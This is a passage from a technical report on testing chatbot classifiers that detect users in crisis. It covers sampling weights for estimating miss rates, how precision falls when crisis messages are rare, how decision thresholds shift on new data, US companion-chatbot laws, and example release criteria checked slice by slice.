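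The main uncertainty is in the bottom row. Finding no crisis messages in a sample of 2,000 puts the upper bound on their rate there at 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which would be 1,470 of the row's 980,000 messages. If there were that many, the classifier's sensitivity would be 17%. Even one crisis message in the sample would have added 490 to the estimated total and cut the sensitivity estimate from 82% to 36%. To show that the row holds fewer than 40 crisis messages, the developer would have to label about 73,500 of its messages without finding any, which would undo most of the reduction in labeling.

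As with active learning, this matters most for a classifier trained on templates. A second detector that works differently, such as a prompted judge, can help by flagging suspicious messages in the bottom row. The developer could then label a larger share of those messages and give them their own weight. The messages still missed would mostly be ones that both detectors overlook.

Each message's weight must be the inverse of its chance of selection. Markov and colleagues also sample with weights, proportional to the square root of the number of samples of each kind, but they do so to make the training data more varied. A developer can't estimate a miss rate from training examples chosen that way without also recording each message's chance of selection and correcting for it.

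### Precision on real traffic

Test sets usually contain far more crisis messages than real traffic, so developers have to calculate the precision they can expect in use:

precision = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

Here *p* is the prevalence. The table shows how this causes the drop in precision for Verily's filter, assuming 10,000 messages, 200 (2%) of them crisis messages.

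| | Rates from the simulated set | Rates from the NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .990 | .982 |
| Specificity | .992 | .859 |
| Crisis messages flagged, of 200 | 198 | 196 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 9,800 | 78 | 1,382 |
| Precision | 72% | 12% |

At a prevalence of 0.04%, the precision would be about 5% with the first set of rates and 0.3% with the second.

Nelson and colleagues make the same projection for the simulated set, with a 95% interval of 58% to 82%, which is wide because the filter raised only seven false alarms there. They project a precision of about 90% for OpenAI's moderation model, but that figure depends on a single false alarm. They conclude that where crises are rare, even the best filters would produce too many false alarms to work without human review.

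Testing on more harmless messages would narrow these intervals, and such messages are easy to find. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. The test set should include many harmless messages that sound alarming.

### Checking the threshold on new data

A threshold that works on one set of messages can fail on the next, even if the classifier still ranks messages fairly well. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the four probes caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts got lower scores. The probes were trained on all of XSTest. If the thresholds came from their scores on those same prompts, part of the drop comes from setting thresholds on training examples, which is another reason to avoid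 doing so.

Tsatsos also tested the probes at the default probability threshold of 0.5, without tuning it on any data. They flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The labels in OR-Bench come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some of these false alarms may be disagreements about policy, but there are far too many for labels alone to explain.

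Replacing the underlying model can also make an existing threshold unreliable. When Tsatsos moved the probes to reasoning models derived from the original four, AUROC on OR-Bench changed by −.015 to +.042, but at the default threshold the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A developer who checked only AUROC after the update would have missed these false positives.

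The developer should choose the threshold on one set of real messages and measure the error rates on another, with neither set used in training. The developer should repeat this check for every new version of the underlying model.

### Release criteria

American law mostly leaves the test criteria to developers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state laws on companion chatbots, three already in effect (New York, California and Hawaii), and crisis protocols are a common theme. California's law comes closest to requiring a test. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*), but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that it doesn't define "evidence-based". From July 2027 operators must also report how many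 crisis referrals they made, but that count doesn't show anything about the people they missed. A second California law, described in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, requires a risk assessment before release and, from 2029, independent audits. Most of its duties start in July 2027. The regular tests it requires check whether children and parents can find and use the safety controls. None of these provisions sets a maximum miss rate or specifies which messages to test on.

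Developers should set their criteria before they see any results, and apply them to each slice of the test, meaning each length band, language or type of conversation. Suppose a service shows a dismissible helpline banner, and its chatbot is a second safeguard. The service might require the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate to be no more than 20% in every slice. It might allow false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary messages, 5% of harmless conversations and 10% of harmless messages that sound alarming.

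| Slice | Crisis cases missed | 95% upper bound on miss rate | False-alarm rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real English messages, all lengths | 9 of 150 | 10% | 0.6% | Pass |
| One to three words | 6 of 20 | 51% | 0.7% | Fail |
| Four to 500 words | 2 of 100 | 6% | 0.5% | Pass |
| More than 500 words | 1 of 30 | 15% | 0.8% | Pass |
| Spanish, written by native speakers | 4 of 60 | 15% | 0.8% | Pass |
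| Spanish and English mixed | 0 of 10 | 26% | 0.9% | Too few cases |
| Whole conversations | 21 of 60 | 46% | 4% | Fail |
| Harmless messages that sound alarming | None in this slice | Not applicable | 8% | Pass |

The classifier missed six of the 20 very short messages, yet the first row alone would have justified releasing it. The mixed-language slice has no misses, but ten cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of 26%. Four more cases without a miss would meet the criterion.

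Because every slice has to pass, a classifier whose true miss rate exceeds 20% in even one slice has at most a 5% chance of passing, provided the test messages represent that slice fairly. The Spanish rows and the conversations are weaker evidence because people wrote them for the test.

A service that alerts relatives would need stricter limits on false alarms, and probably a minimum precision. The service in the example could keep its keyword filter for now, give the classifier the previous message with each short reply, and have a prompted judge read whole conversations. It would then need new test messages for the slices that failed, because it will have used the old ones to guide the repairs.
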